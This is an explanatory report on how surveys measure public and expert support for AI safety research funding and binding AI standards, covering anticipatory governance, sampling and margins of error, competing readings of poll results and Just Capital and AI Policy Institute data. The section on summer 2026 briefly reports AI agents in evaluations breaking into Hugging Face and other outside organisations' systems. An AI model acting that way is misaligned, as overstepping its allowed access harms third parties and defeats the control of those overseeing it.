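# Public and professional support for AI safety research and binding standards before advanced AI arrives: what surveys show

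## What anticipatory governance means and how support for it is measured

Anticipatory governance means preparing institutions, research and rules for a technology before anyone knows its effects, and revising them as evidence comes in. For artificial intelligence (AI), it consists mainly of two proposals. The first is for governments and companies to spend more on AI safety research, which aims to reduce the risk that AI systems cause serious harm by accident, misuse or loss of control. The second is for governments to hold developers to binding standards, meaning requirements that an outside body can enforce.

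Polls regularly find that large majorities support acting on advanced AI before it arrives, though most of the recent ones covered only Americans. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the research and found the Global South starkly underrepresented. Pollsters also use "advanced AI" loosely, for anything from the most capable current models to machines smarter than people. How to interpret a majority therefore depends a good deal on what the pollsters asked and whom they surveyed.

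### Anticipation without prediction

The idea took shape in work on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms. Around 2001 the US government was putting more than $400 million a year into the field and promising sweeping benefits, while the technology entrepreneur Bill Joy warned of disaster from self-replicating machines. Guston and Sarewitz (2002), in *Real-time technology assessment*, argued that people could act without first settling which forecast was right. They noted that forecasters cannot predict an individual hurricane far in advance, yet building codes, land-use planning and emergency plans greatly reduce the damage. For technologies they recommended small, informed steps, with close monitoring and correction after each, much as the US Federal Reserve adjusts interest rates a little at a time.

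The same paper used the phrase "anticipatory governance" for something it described as impossible, because the development of technology is largely unpredictable. The phrase later came to mean nearly the opposite. Guston (2010), in *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies*, defined it as a capacity, spread throughout society, to manage new technologies "while such management is still possible", and stressed that anticipating is different from predicting. By this definition, a government can prepare well for AI without knowing whether or when a given ability will arrive.

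Guston built the capacity from three activities: foresight, engagement and integration. In foresight, researchers write several plausible futures for people to debate, without picking the most likely one. In engagement, scientists and the public exchange views. In 2008, his centre at Arizona State University organised a citizens' forum across six American locations, where lay people deliberated about nanotechnology and human enhancement. In integration, social scientists work alongside scientists and engineers, and Guston reported that such collaborations changed laboratory practice. Barben, Fisher and colleagues argued in *Anticipatory Governance of Nanotechnology* (2008) that the three have to run together, because citizens need futures to discuss and laboratory researchers need to know what citizens value. The OECD's *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* has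 similar core elements and adds adaptive regulation and international cooperation.

Opinion polling was part of this programme from the beginning. Guston's centre surveyed both the public and scientists, and Guston and Sarewitz wanted surveys to track changing attitudes and give early warning of conflict. But polls carry information in only one direction. Respondents choose among answers that somebody else wrote, usually within seconds, and learn nothing from the researchers. Critics of anticipatory governance have also doubted how much the public can contribute at so early a stage. Guston's *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014) responded to the objection that people knew almost nothing about nanotechnology. AI is more familiar. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every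 week. That experience gives people some help in answering questions about chatbots, but less in answering questions about systems that nobody has built.

In regulation after harm, lawmakers wait for injuries before writing rules to prevent more of them. Guston and Sarewitz observed that public concern also usually mobilises only once a technology is on the market, and that for the internal combustion engine it did so long afterwards. Waiting produces better evidence but has drawbacks, which Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) described for European AI policy in *Governing rapid technological change*, using two older ideas. Under the Collingridge dilemma, the risks of a technology are hard to foresee until people use it at scale, and by then it is hard to regulate. The "pacing problem" is that laws take years to pass while the technology keeps developing.

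Bengio and colleagues described an "evidence dilemma" in which early action can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. This is why the definition of anticipatory governance includes revision. A legislature that passes a strict AI law early but never reviews it is not practising anticipatory governance. Polls that ask only whether people support a rule today do not measure their views on when to loosen or tighten it.

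### Research money and binding standards

Alignment research is the part of AI safety research that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. Safety research also includes testing models for dangerous abilities and developing safeguards against misuse. Funding can come from taxpayers, AI companies or charities, so a person who tells a pollster that there should be "more research" may have any of these sources in mind. A question about public spending that states a sum or a rival use for the money is a more demanding test of support.

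Rules come in many forms. Guston placed a range of options between letting a technology run and banning it, among them licences, legal liability, treaties, standards, testing regimes and codes of conduct. They differ greatly in force:

- A law imposes a duty, usually with a penalty for breaking it.
- Under a licensing scheme, a developer needs permission before it builds or releases a system.
- An independent safety standard sets out technical requirements that some body other than the developer has written. It binds only if a law, a regulator or a contract obliges the developer to meet it.
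- A voluntary code or pledge lasts as long as the company that made it chooses to keep it.

Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025 for managing the risks of their most capable models. They described most such initiatives as voluntary, with a few jurisdictions beginning to turn some practices into legal requirements. A survey respondent who agrees that AI companies "should follow safety standards" could be content with mostly voluntary ones, so a question measures support for binding standards only if it mentions a requirement or an enforcer.

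Even a statute can be weakly binding. Ojanen and colleagues consulted European policymakers, academics and think-tank staff, who broadly agreed that the durability of AI regulation would depend more on implementation and enforcement than on technical detail or scope. Polls rarely cover how rules would be implemented or enforced.

Safety standards should also be distinguished from ethical standards, which concern fairness between groups, honesty towards users and the professional conduct of those who build AI. The two overlap, since a model that deceives its operators raises questions of both honesty and safety, but official bodies do separate them. Bengio and colleagues confined their 2026 report to risks that arise with the most capable systems, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and left fairness, privacy and accountability to other assessments.

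Most polls on advanced AI focus on safety. A typical example is the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), which reports on a survey of American likely voters. The survey's "mandatory standards" option covered preventing the use of AI to create bioweapons and preventing AI from evading human control. Choosing that option doesn't show whether someone also wants rules on biased hiring software. The polls therefore give only partial evidence of support for ethical standards, mainly from questions about measures that both safety and ethical standards would cover, such as transparency or whistleblower protection.

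### How pollsters choose whom to ask

A pollster questions a small group and draws conclusions about a large one. The accuracy of those conclusions depends first on how people came to be in the small group.

In a probability sample, each member of the population has a known chance of selection. NORC at the University of Chicago runs the AmeriSpeak panel on this principle. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported on a survey of 2,140 adults from the panel, some of whom answered online and some by telephone. Such panels are expensive to recruit and maintain. Many of the people recruiters approach refuse, so the chance that a given person will answer is unknown even though the chance of selection is known.

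An opt-in panel consists of people who volunteered to take online surveys, often for small rewards. Surveying one is quick and cheap. The AI Policy Institute obtained 1,007 responses on 10 and 11 June 2026 using panels from the company Cint. Most Americans have never joined a panel, so they had no chance of being in the sample, and the chance for those who have joined is unknown.

For a voter-file sample, a pollster draws names at random from official lists of registered voters and contacts those people by telephone, text message, email or post. The lists show who voted in past elections (though not for whom), which helps pollsters identify likely voters. They omit adults who never registered, and contact details for many registered voters are missing or out of date.

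No official list of AI experts exists, so researchers compile one from people who have published papers. The best-known survey to do this is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes its methods in detail. In 2023 the organisers wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone they could reach who had published at five leading conferences or in one journal, and 2,778 replied, a response rate of 15%. Because they invited everyone on the list, random sampling error hardly matters, but the results could still be affected by non-response bias, which arises when those who answer differ in their views from those who do not. The organisers tried to limit it by paying respondents, sending reminders and describing the subject only as "the future of AI progress", so that worry about AI risk would not decide who replied. Participation was still uneven, and women, for example, took part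 at about two-thirds of the overall rate. A comparable survey of AI researchers by another team had a response rate of 4%.

Much smaller expert panels can bring out arguments that a large poll would miss, but their percentages do not describe any wider profession. For example, Ojanen and colleagues invited 203 specialists to a Policy Delphi, a survey in several rounds that maps disagreement among experts. Of those invited, 29 responded, very few of them from industry.

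After the interviews, pollsters weight the responses so that the sample matches the population. Suppose a sample of 1,000 people contains 700 women and 300 men, while the population is half women and half men. The pollster counts each woman as about 0.71 of a person and each man as about 1.67. The 300 men then account for half the result, so any peculiarity among them affects it more. The weighted sample is only as precise as an unweighted random sample of about 840 people.

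### What a margin of error covers

Suppose the AI Policy Institute had drawn its 1,007 likely voters purely at random, and that all of them had answered. For a result near 50%, where sampling uncertainty is greatest, the margin of error at the usual 95% confidence level would be:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,007) ≈ 0.031

A simple random sample of 1,007 people would have a margin of error of about 3.1 percentage points. The institute reports 4.2, and weighting is the likely reason for the difference. The two figures can be used to estimate the design effect, which is the factor by which a survey's design increases the variance of its results compared with a simple random sample of the same size. Variance is proportional to the square of the margin, so the design effect is (4.2 ÷ 3.09)², or about 1.85. Dividing 1,007 by 1.85 gives an effective sample size of about 545. Because the institute rounds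 its margin to one decimal place, the effective size could be anywhere from about 530 to 560.

The margin of error grows quickly for smaller groups. The sample included about 339 Republicans, and if the same design effect applies to them, their margin of error is roughly 7 points. Chance could easily produce a five-point gap between the parties.

The NORC survey's reported margin of 2.9 points on 2,140 interviews implies a design effect of about 1.87, almost the same as for the opt-in sample. The case for probability sampling therefore rests on what the margin means rather than on its size. With a probability sample, the margin describes how far results would vary if the pollster drew the sample repeatedly. An opt-in poll involves no such draw, so its margin holds only if weighting has removed every difference between panel volunteers and other people that affects their answers.

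That is a strong assumption for a poll about AI. The AI Policy Institute weighted its sample by gender, race and ethnicity, education, age and 2024 presidential vote, but not by time spent online or trust in technology companies. In 2023, it paid the polling firm YouGov to repeat a set of its questions, and YouGov got similar answers. But YouGov's panel is also opt-in, so the check would not have revealed a bias that volunteers on both panels share.

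The margin of error also doesn't account for wording effects or for respondents who answer falsely or without reading. Sampling error alone could not reverse a result as lopsided as the institute's 78% to 8% for mandatory standards over no regulation. Who responded and how the question's wording affected their answers are more serious concerns.

### Polls before and after the summer of 2026

Dreksler and colleagues noted that poll results depend heavily on timing, as well as on wording and sampling, and events moved fast in 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured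 tests, according to the Anadolu Agency. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling for the industry to coordinate on the speed of progress, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with him. Later that month, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models.

The AI Policy Institute finished its interviews a month before the Hugging Face attack. NORC conducted its interviews from 24 to 28 September, while the OpenAI pause was in the news. The difference between the two polls' results would not measure the effect of the summer's events on opinion, because the institute questioned likely voters from opt-in panels, NORC questioned adults from a probability panel, and the wording differed. To show a shift, a pollster would have to ask the same question of the same kind of sample at both times.

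## Four readings of the poll results

People who accept the same poll figures draw different conclusions from them. Organisations that favour regulation see them as a mandate to act. Some pollsters think the support is widespread but weakly held. Leading Republicans and technology companies argue that early rules impose costs that respondents don't bear or notice. A team at University College London (UCL) argues that the debate focuses on the wrong dangers.

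### A mandate to act

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that tries to steer AI away from large-scale risks, presented a survey of 2,000 American adults as "a clear mandate for policymakers and industry leaders" in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The consumer group Public Citizen collected dozens of polls in *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026) and warned that lawmakers who side with the industry are "on the wrong side of public opinion".

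The argument starts from the large majorities in the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, where respondents favored oversight by at least five to two in each of eight wordings of the question. Democrats and Republicans were only two to six points apart on the main safety questions. That agreement matters because a rule that only one party wants may not survive a change of government.

Advocates add that majorities still support regulation when pollsters present the case against it. The AI Policy Institute mainly used forced-choice questions, which make respondents pick between stated alternatives, so people could not simply agree with a pleasant-sounding statement. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that, in a survey by the polling firm Change Research, a majority of voters preferred stricter rules even when the question warned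 that America might lose its lead in AI to China, the drawback opponents stress most. Most voters in an earlier survey by the same firm wanted to keep that lead, so indifference to losing it is unlikely to explain the result.

Advocates then compare these preferences with what companies and governments are doing. Only 5% of the Future of Life Institute's respondents supported fast, unregulated development, while the leading companies describe themselves as racing. In December 2025, President Donald Trump ordered federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws. In *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, the security technologist Schneier (2026) wrote that the order "explicitly challenges the will of voters".

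Another premise, usually unstated, is that elected representatives should give a large, lasting, bipartisan majority what it wants, at least when it wants protection from serious harm. Without this premise, the polls would describe opinion, but nobody would be obliged to act on it.

The advocates disagree about which policies the polls support. Most respondents to the Future of Life Institute's poll wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers could prove it safe, but voters polled by the AI Policy Institute preferred mandatory standards to a ban on more powerful systems by about three to one. Public Citizen wrote of support for "aggressive regulation or prohibition of AI", treating the two as a single demand. The polls show most clearly that voters prefer some binding rules to none.

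If the polls do amount to a mandate, a good survey should find that most people still want binding standards after hearing the best arguments against them and a realistic account of what people would have to give up. The same people should give similar answers six months later, and those who know more about AI should be at least as supportive as those who know less. There is already some evidence for the last prediction. The Future of Life Institute measured how well its respondents understood AI and reported that those who knew more wanted tighter safeguards.

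### Wide but shallow support

In April 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities (2023) polled about 2,400 American adults on AI risk. Most wanted a federal agency to regulate AI, but the researchers thought the topic was probably new to most respondents. They said more work was needed to make sure such questions were not collecting "pseudo-opinions". Survey researchers also call these non-attitudes, meaning answers that people make up on the spot because they had no view beforehand.

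Most people have never had to decide how a government should treat advanced AI. When a pollster asks, many answer anyway and take their cues from the question. Rethink Priorities compared its results with a Monmouth University poll from January 2023, which described AI as "computers that can think for themselves". Only 9% of Monmouth's respondents expected AI to do more good than harm, compared with 48% of Rethink Priorities' respondents three months later. The two polls offered different answer options, and Rethink Priorities could not identify the cause of the gap, but opinion is unlikely to have shifted that much in that time.

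The two organisations also asked about an AI regulator modelled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. Their wording was very similar, but Monmouth found 55% in favour and Rethink Priorities found 70%. Both found majority support, but the results differed by 15 points, and advocates rely heavily on the size of the majority when they speak of a mandate.

Those who think the support is shallow also argue that AI has low salience, meaning that it matters little to people compared with other issues. Nearly three-quarters of Rethink Priorities' respondents worried little or not at all about AI in daily life. Three years later, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported the same pattern in a poll for the magazine The Argument. Over a quarter of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but very few put it among their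 top two issues. Jain attributed this to the danger staying theoretical for voters until they see an effect on their own lives. Politicians lose few votes by ignoring such a preference, and an opponent with a good advertising campaign might reverse it.

Shallow opinion can also harden quickly. Jain compared AI with the end of Roe v. Wade, the ruling that had protected abortion rights. Ending Roe was unpopular, but polls did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans in 2022 until the ruling was overturned. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that AI would matter to voters in the same way only after a crisis. On this view, today's majorities are a poor guide to what people will want after a disaster, or after a year of rising prices that a politician blames on AI rules.

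Despite its warning, Rethink Priorities expected Americans to be receptive to well-designed regulation and doubted only that more extreme proposals would have mass appeal. Support for both a regulator and a pause outweighed opposition in every demographic group it examined.

The evidence on salience may also be going out of date. In January 2026, Blue Rose Research (2026) found that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues but had gained more importance over the previous year than any other. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cited an NBC exit poll from the November midterm elections in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate.

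The change is striking if it reflects concern about AI safety, but the result covers AI and data centres together. Superville and Tang (2026) reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* that Americans in both parties were alarmed about the farmland and water that data centres use, and about rising electricity bills. Voters angry about their power bills may have no view on how companies should test their models for dangerous abilities.

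If support is shallow, a good survey should find that small changes in wording change the results a lot, and that many people choose "don't know" when the pollster offers it. It should also find that few people mention AI when asked an open question about the country's problems, and that many change their answer when asked the same question again later.

### Costs that respondents do not see

Opponents of early regulation base their case on competition with China. In a September 2025 statement in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz: AI Policy Should Harness the Power of American Ingenuity*, the committee's Republican chairman, Ted Cruz, argued that the country that leads in AI will set the values that govern its use everywhere, and that a Chinese victory would risk a world order "built on surveillance and coercion". Trump has gone further. According to Superville and Tang, he said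 in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI wins" and that winning would help address the technology's risks.

On this account, the American lead in AI is too short to risk. Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* quotes David Sacks, the entrepreneur who formerly held that White House role, as saying in June 2026 that the country was "only six to nine months ahead". He feared that an "FDA for AI" would use up those months. In July, Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported his reaction to a strong new Chinese model. Sacks, who still co-chaired the council that advises Trump on science and technology, criticised proposals for federal agencies to approve models before release, because the rest of the world "won't play by our rules". If he is right, such a scheme could give up the lead without making AI developed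 elsewhere any safer.

The argument also depends on rules slowing companies down. Trump's order of December 2025, as printed in the Federal Register (2025), says that to win, American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". It objects in particular to a patchwork of 50 state regimes, which it says is hardest on start-ups. Cruz similarly said that audits and risk assessments threatened to burden start-ups with "heavy compliance costs", as the privacy association IAPP reported. In September 2026 Trump wrote that strong regulation would drive AI companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy" (quoted in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026).

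The chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body for technology companies, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Almost all of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate shows what the industry thinks is at stake, but it is weak evidence of how much state laws would cost the government.

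Finally, opponents doubt that new rules are urgent. Cruz said that judges already apply consumer protection, negligence and copyright law to AI, and that using AI does not make illegal conduct legal. Sacks saw "very little evidence" of an imminent catastrophe and called the mood "almost like a moral panic". He accepted, though, that some models raised serious cybersecurity concerns, and said he was open to evidence. A month later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. That attack is surely relevant evidence, even if it does not show that governments should approve models in advance.

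These arguments are about regulation, and applying them to polls takes a further step. People who tell a pollster that AI companies should meet safety standards don't pay for compliance. They are unlikely to notice products that start-ups never launched, and few know how far ahead American companies are. A majority could therefore sincerely support regulation while considering only its benefits. Sacks has even counted public opinion among the threats to the American lead, and Fortune (2026) reported his warning that pessimism about AI could lose the race.

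Cruz has suggested elections as another measure of what the public wants. After a Senate hearing in May 2025, he credited voters with electing a president and Congress focused on beating China, according to Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*. But he also called AI a "sleeper issue" in that election, and people who voted on inflation or immigration were not endorsing a policy on AI. Democrats have since won majorities in both houses in the 2026 midterms, so the same measure would now count against him.

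Neither Cruz nor Trump opposes every rule. Trump's order calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and says that his proposed legislation should leave state child-safety laws alone. Reports of his later remarks differ. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* reports that he told a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026 that America opposes "any form of robust regulation". Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes the phrase as "globalist regulation", which would suggest that he objects mainly to international rules. Either way, a poll respondent who chooses "mandatory standards" might be content with a lighter national standard than advocates have in mind.

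Some critics deny that safety and leadership conflict. *You Don’t Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argues that Americans will use AI more if they have reason to trust it, so federal standards would help the country win. In *An open letter to David Sacks*, the cognitive scientist Marcus accepts that China is closing the gap but denies that American regulation is the reason. If either is right, the drawback respondents are overlooking is smaller than Sacks supposes.

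If majorities are in favor because respondents don't see the drawbacks, a good survey should find less support as the drawbacks become more specific and personal. Higher prices, or a named industry moving abroad, would be a harder test than the rather abstract possibility of "ceding the lead". People who would have to comply with the rules, such as the founders of AI start-ups, should also be less supportive than the general public.

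### The wrong dangers

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue that a few technology leaders and prominent scientists dominate public debate with extreme promises and threats that crowd out more ordinary concerns. They also draw on research in the sociology of technology that predicts people close to a technology will be less certain about it than those one step removed. On this reading, confident predictions of doom or abundance are a poor guide to what most researchers think.

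Surveys can reproduce the distortion. AI Impacts' 2023 survey asked researchers to put a probability on human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. The UCL team argued that this question treats researchers as forecasters, hides how much they differ, and leaves them no room to describe risk in their own way. The team instead asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what one thing worried them most. About 3% named existential risk, fewer than named malicious use, misinformation or jobs. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam read through the answers for the team and described the concerns as "plural, immediate, and socially-grounded".

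The public seems to have similar priorities. When the team compared its results with an official survey of the British public, both groups most often picked disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime from a list of possible harms. O'Donovan and colleagues concluded that policymakers should work on harms that already concern people instead of speculating about future ones. The critic van Erven argued this more harshly in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, calling vague talk of catastrophe a "smokescreen" for more urgent problems.

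Unlike Sacks, the UCL team is not arguing for lighter regulation. Two-thirds of its respondents thought that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the effects. The team would question which rules the polls appear to endorse. The AI Policy Institute's standards were aimed at bioweapons and loss of control, and one alternative was no regulation. Someone worried mainly about scams or losing their job might well choose the standards, and so be counted as supporting priorities they do not share.

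The 3% figure supports only limited conclusions. A question about a person's greatest worry does not show what else worries them or which rules they would support. A researcher who puts malicious use first might want the same standards on bioweapons as one who fears extinction. Karanam herself wrote that the figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI or aligning it with human values. The team collected its answers in summer 2024, before the incidents of 2026, and warned against comparing its international sample too precisely with a British one.

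Results also depend on which question is asked. When the Future of Life Institute asked Americans to rate reasons for not developing advanced AI, the highest-rated ones involved human extinction or enfeeblement and the concentration of power. So people may rate extinction highly when a pollster lists it, yet seldom raise it themselves. Both results can be accurate, because people can accept a reason as serious without it being the first that comes to mind.

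*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that those least familiar with safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. They may be less concerned partly because they don't know the arguments, but people who are already worried are also more likely to read those arguments. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts' research, told Scientific American that at least one survey should ask researchers about existential risk, and that the different concerns together give a general reason for care.

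If the UCL team is right, both researchers and the public should mention current harms far more often than extinction when asked open-ended questions. Rules against fraud, misuse of data and disinformation should be at least as popular as rules against loss of control. Support for a standard should also hardly change when the pollster removes catastrophic risks from its description.

### Where the positions part

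Someone could hold several of these views at once, believing, for example, that most people want binding standards, that few have thought much about them, and that the standards are worth having anyway. But the views lead to different expectations about evidence.

The readings differ most clearly in what they predict when a poll question states the cost of regulation. Advocates of regulation expect majority support to survive. Those who think the support is shallow and those who stress hidden costs both expect it to shrink, but for different reasons. A pollster could test the two explanations by randomly varying the cost shown to respondents. If people are weighing a real trade-off, support should fall steadily as the cost rises. If they are making up answers, a trivial change of wording could move the result as much as doubling the cost.

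Funding safety research need not slow any developer down, so a person could accept everything Sacks and Cruz say about regulation and still want the government to fund more research. If support for research is shallow, it should weaken when a poll question mentions a sum or a rival use for the money. The UCL team's argument suggests that people would want much of the money to go to research on harms they already see.

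On enforcement, voters polled by the AI Policy Institute preferred government-led standards to company-led ones, but that preference doesn't settle whether states or the federal government should set them. Trump wants a single national rulebook, while half of those voters would let states act until Congress does. Opinion abroad also matters, because Sacks's objection assumes that other countries will not adopt similar rules. His objection would be weaker if people in those countries wanted the same restrictions and their governments adopted them.

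If AI researchers and other professionals want binding standards as much as the public does, the public's support is harder to attribute to panic or ignorance of the technology. If they want them much less, they may know more about the drawbacks of such standards or have a financial interest in avoiding them.

Forecasts matter because Sacks portrays the demand for regulation as a response to "imminent catastrophe". If he is right, people who expect advanced AI to arrive late should be much less supportive of early rules. Advocates of anticipatory governance would expect a smaller difference, since people can prepare for a technology without agreeing on when it will arrive.

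Surveys can also test whether people hold settled opinions, by questioning the same respondents again or letting them hear both sides before they answer. But no poll can show whether binding standards would make America lose its lead in AI, or how far a legislature should defer to a majority that may be wrong about that effect.

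## Does the public want more money spent on safety research?

Few pollsters have asked the public directly about spending on AI safety research. Many more have asked about rules, and people often cite the answers as if they also showed support for research. Gallup found that 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, but the question didn't cover research or its funding.

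### The share of company budgets

Just Capital, a nonprofit that surveys Americans about how companies should behave, has come closest to asking directly whether the public wants more money spent on AI safety research. With the polling firm Harris Poll, it has asked the public what share of a company's AI investment should go to safety, and it has asked investors and executives about the same topic. Its *American Public, Investor, and Executive Perspectives on Responsible AI Deployment* (2025) words the item as "percentage of total AI investment that companies should spend on AI safety". Its *Spring 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives on Responsible AI* (2026) and *Mid-Year 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives on Responsible AI* (2026) add that the total excludes infrastructure.

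| Survey | Public | Investors | Executives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | 2,052 adults; a majority said more than 5% | 98 people; 57% said more than 5% | 111 people; they tended to plan for 1–5% |
| January 2026 | 1,000 adults; 59% said more than 5% | 100 people; 49% said more than 5% | 103 people; 66% said up to 5% |
| April 2026 | 1,000 adults; 59% said more than 5% | About 100 people; 56% said more than 5% | 105 people; 54% said up to 5% |

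In January, about a quarter of the public chose "up to 5%" and almost nobody chose zero. The remaining 15% or so were presumably unsure.

The public's answer looks very stable across the three surveys, but they sampled different groups. The autumn survey covered adults in general. The January and April surveys included only people who used AI or had some interest in it, which excluded about 28% of adults in January and 20% in April. The excluded people might care less about AI safety than everyone else, or they might avoid AI because it worries them, so it is hard to say whether leaving them out raised or lowered the measured support.

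Just Capital called the fall among investors between autumn and January "a modest but real recalibration", which seems too strong. The autumn investors were attending a charity's conference, while a research company recruited the January ones. Just Capital warned that comparisons between the two groups were only directional. Even random samples of 100 people would each have a margin of error of about 10 points. The 12-point drop in executives choosing "up to 5%" could also be chance, since two random samples of that size can easily differ by up to 13 points.

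A bigger problem is what respondents took "AI safety" to mean. The executives came from organisations with at least 500 employees, most of which probably use AI rather than develop it. A medical device manufacturer's head of technology, interviewed by Just Capital about safety investment, talked about securing the design documents that the company feeds into its AI. That is ordinary data protection, which has little to do with alignment research.

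The public may not have had alignment in mind either. In January, all three groups ranked misinformation and malicious use as the two most threatening safety risks, ahead of loss of control. This fits the University College London team's prediction that people would want much of the money spent on addressing harms they already see.

### Whether 5% is a meaningful threshold

Just Capital (2025) said when it published the first results that 5% of AI investment would come to "hundreds of billions" of dollars. Even $200 billion would require a total investment of $4 trillion, and the announcement gave no such total. The later surveys also exclude infrastructure, which includes some of the largest costs of AI, such as data centres. Respondents probably had no particular sum in mind.

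Just Capital's own surveys allow a better test because they use the same threshold for a different cause. In April, 59% of the public wanted companies to spend more than 5% of AI investment on safety, and 58% wanted them to spend more than 5% on workers displaced by AI. Investors favored safety, with 56% choosing more than 5% for safety and 43% for displaced workers. The gap was wider among executives in January, when about 30% chose more than 5% for safety and 7% did so for displaced workers.

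The near-identical public figures for the two causes suggest that many people chose "more than 5%" to say that a cause deserved a good deal of money. They could also choose it for both causes without giving anything up. The result is evidence that most people think safety deserves serious spending, but not that they have a considered preference for 6% over 4%.

It also doesn't show that people want companies to spend more than they do now. Just Capital reported in October 2025 that the leading developers and users of AI had not disclosed how much they spent on safety. If a company already spent 8%, someone who answered "more than 5%" might be satisfied with that.

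Counting published papers cannot fill this gap. The share of AI papers that concern safety depends heavily on whether the researcher counts topics such as robustness or privacy as safety. One paper may cost a thousand times as much as another, and companies don't publish all of their safety work. A low share of papers would suggest that little research effort goes to safety, but nobody could compare it directly with 5% of investment.

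Just Capital did pose a mild trade-off in January, when it asked respondents to choose their top three uses for companies' AI profits from a list of seven. The public most often chose investment in the workforce (61%) and lower prices (55%). Fewer chose "Data safety & security efforts", even though safety and security was the public's leading concern about AI. That option is narrower than safety research, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people who worry most about safety may prefer that the money go elsewhere when they have to choose.

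### Research bodies and mandates

The AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Toplines* reports the same people's answers to questions about research bodies and about rules, so the two can be compared. The institute surveyed 1,228 Americans from 19 to 21 January 2025, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. Three questions concerned the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, or the US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST.

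| Proposal | For | Against | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety mandates, against no regulation | 73% | 7% | 20% |
| Mandatory cybersecurity standards for AI companies | 68% | 9% | 23% |
| The same standards, after arguments on both sides | 64% | 15% | 21% |
| Outlawing exports of powerful models to adversaries | 63% | 15% | 23% |
| Safety mandates, against a temporary ban on larger systems | 58% | 20% | 22% |
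| Authorising the US AI Safety Institute in law | 56% | 12% | 32% |
| A temporary ban on larger systems, against no regulation | 48% | 18% | 34% |
| A bill authorising the institute and adding testing facilities and research prizes | 47% | 16% | 38% |
| A foundation to support NIST's work | 43% | 18% | 39% |

The survey also asked how America should keep its lead over China. Export controls and security requirements were chosen by 45% of respondents, and subsidies and lighter regulation by 25%. On priorities for AI policy, 52% chose keeping powerful models from America's enemies and 27% chose freedom for developers to innovate. Half of the respondents were more concerned than excited about AI, and a quarter were more excited than concerned.

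The institute ran the poll for the publication Transformer, whose report shows how news coverage can neglect research. *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* led with the 73% support for mandates, mentioned the 56% support for the AI Safety Institute further down, and left out the foundation and the bill, the two least popular research proposals.

Question format explains some of the difference. The 73% comes from a forced choice in which the only alternative was no regulation of developers, an option that few people like. The research questions asked people to support or oppose a single proposal. The question on mandatory cybersecurity standards is a fairer comparison with the AI Safety Institute question, because both asked for support or opposition and neither gave opposing arguments. The standards still had 12 points more support than the institute.

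Much of the remaining gap comes from people who were unsure. Among those who took a side, 88% supported cybersecurity standards, 82% supported authorising the AI Safety Institute, 75% supported the bill and 70% supported the foundation. Most people understand what it means to require a company to protect its systems, but fewer know what NIST does or why it matters whether Congress has authorised an office inside it.

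The details of the proposals may have put people off too. The foundation would have taken private and philanthropic money because NIST was short of federal funding. People who wanted taxpayers to fund NIST properly, or who distrusted AI companies, could reasonably have opposed it. The bill combined safety work with prizes for "AI breakthroughs", which might sound like a way to speed up AI. The pollster also described the AI Safety Institute as a source of voluntary standards, which would appeal less to people who want mandatory ones.

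Party probably affected support for the institute as well. Among Democrats, 63% supported authorising it, compared with 48% of Republicans, while 74% of each party chose mandates over no regulation. The Biden administration had created the institute, and Donald Trump took office during the survey.

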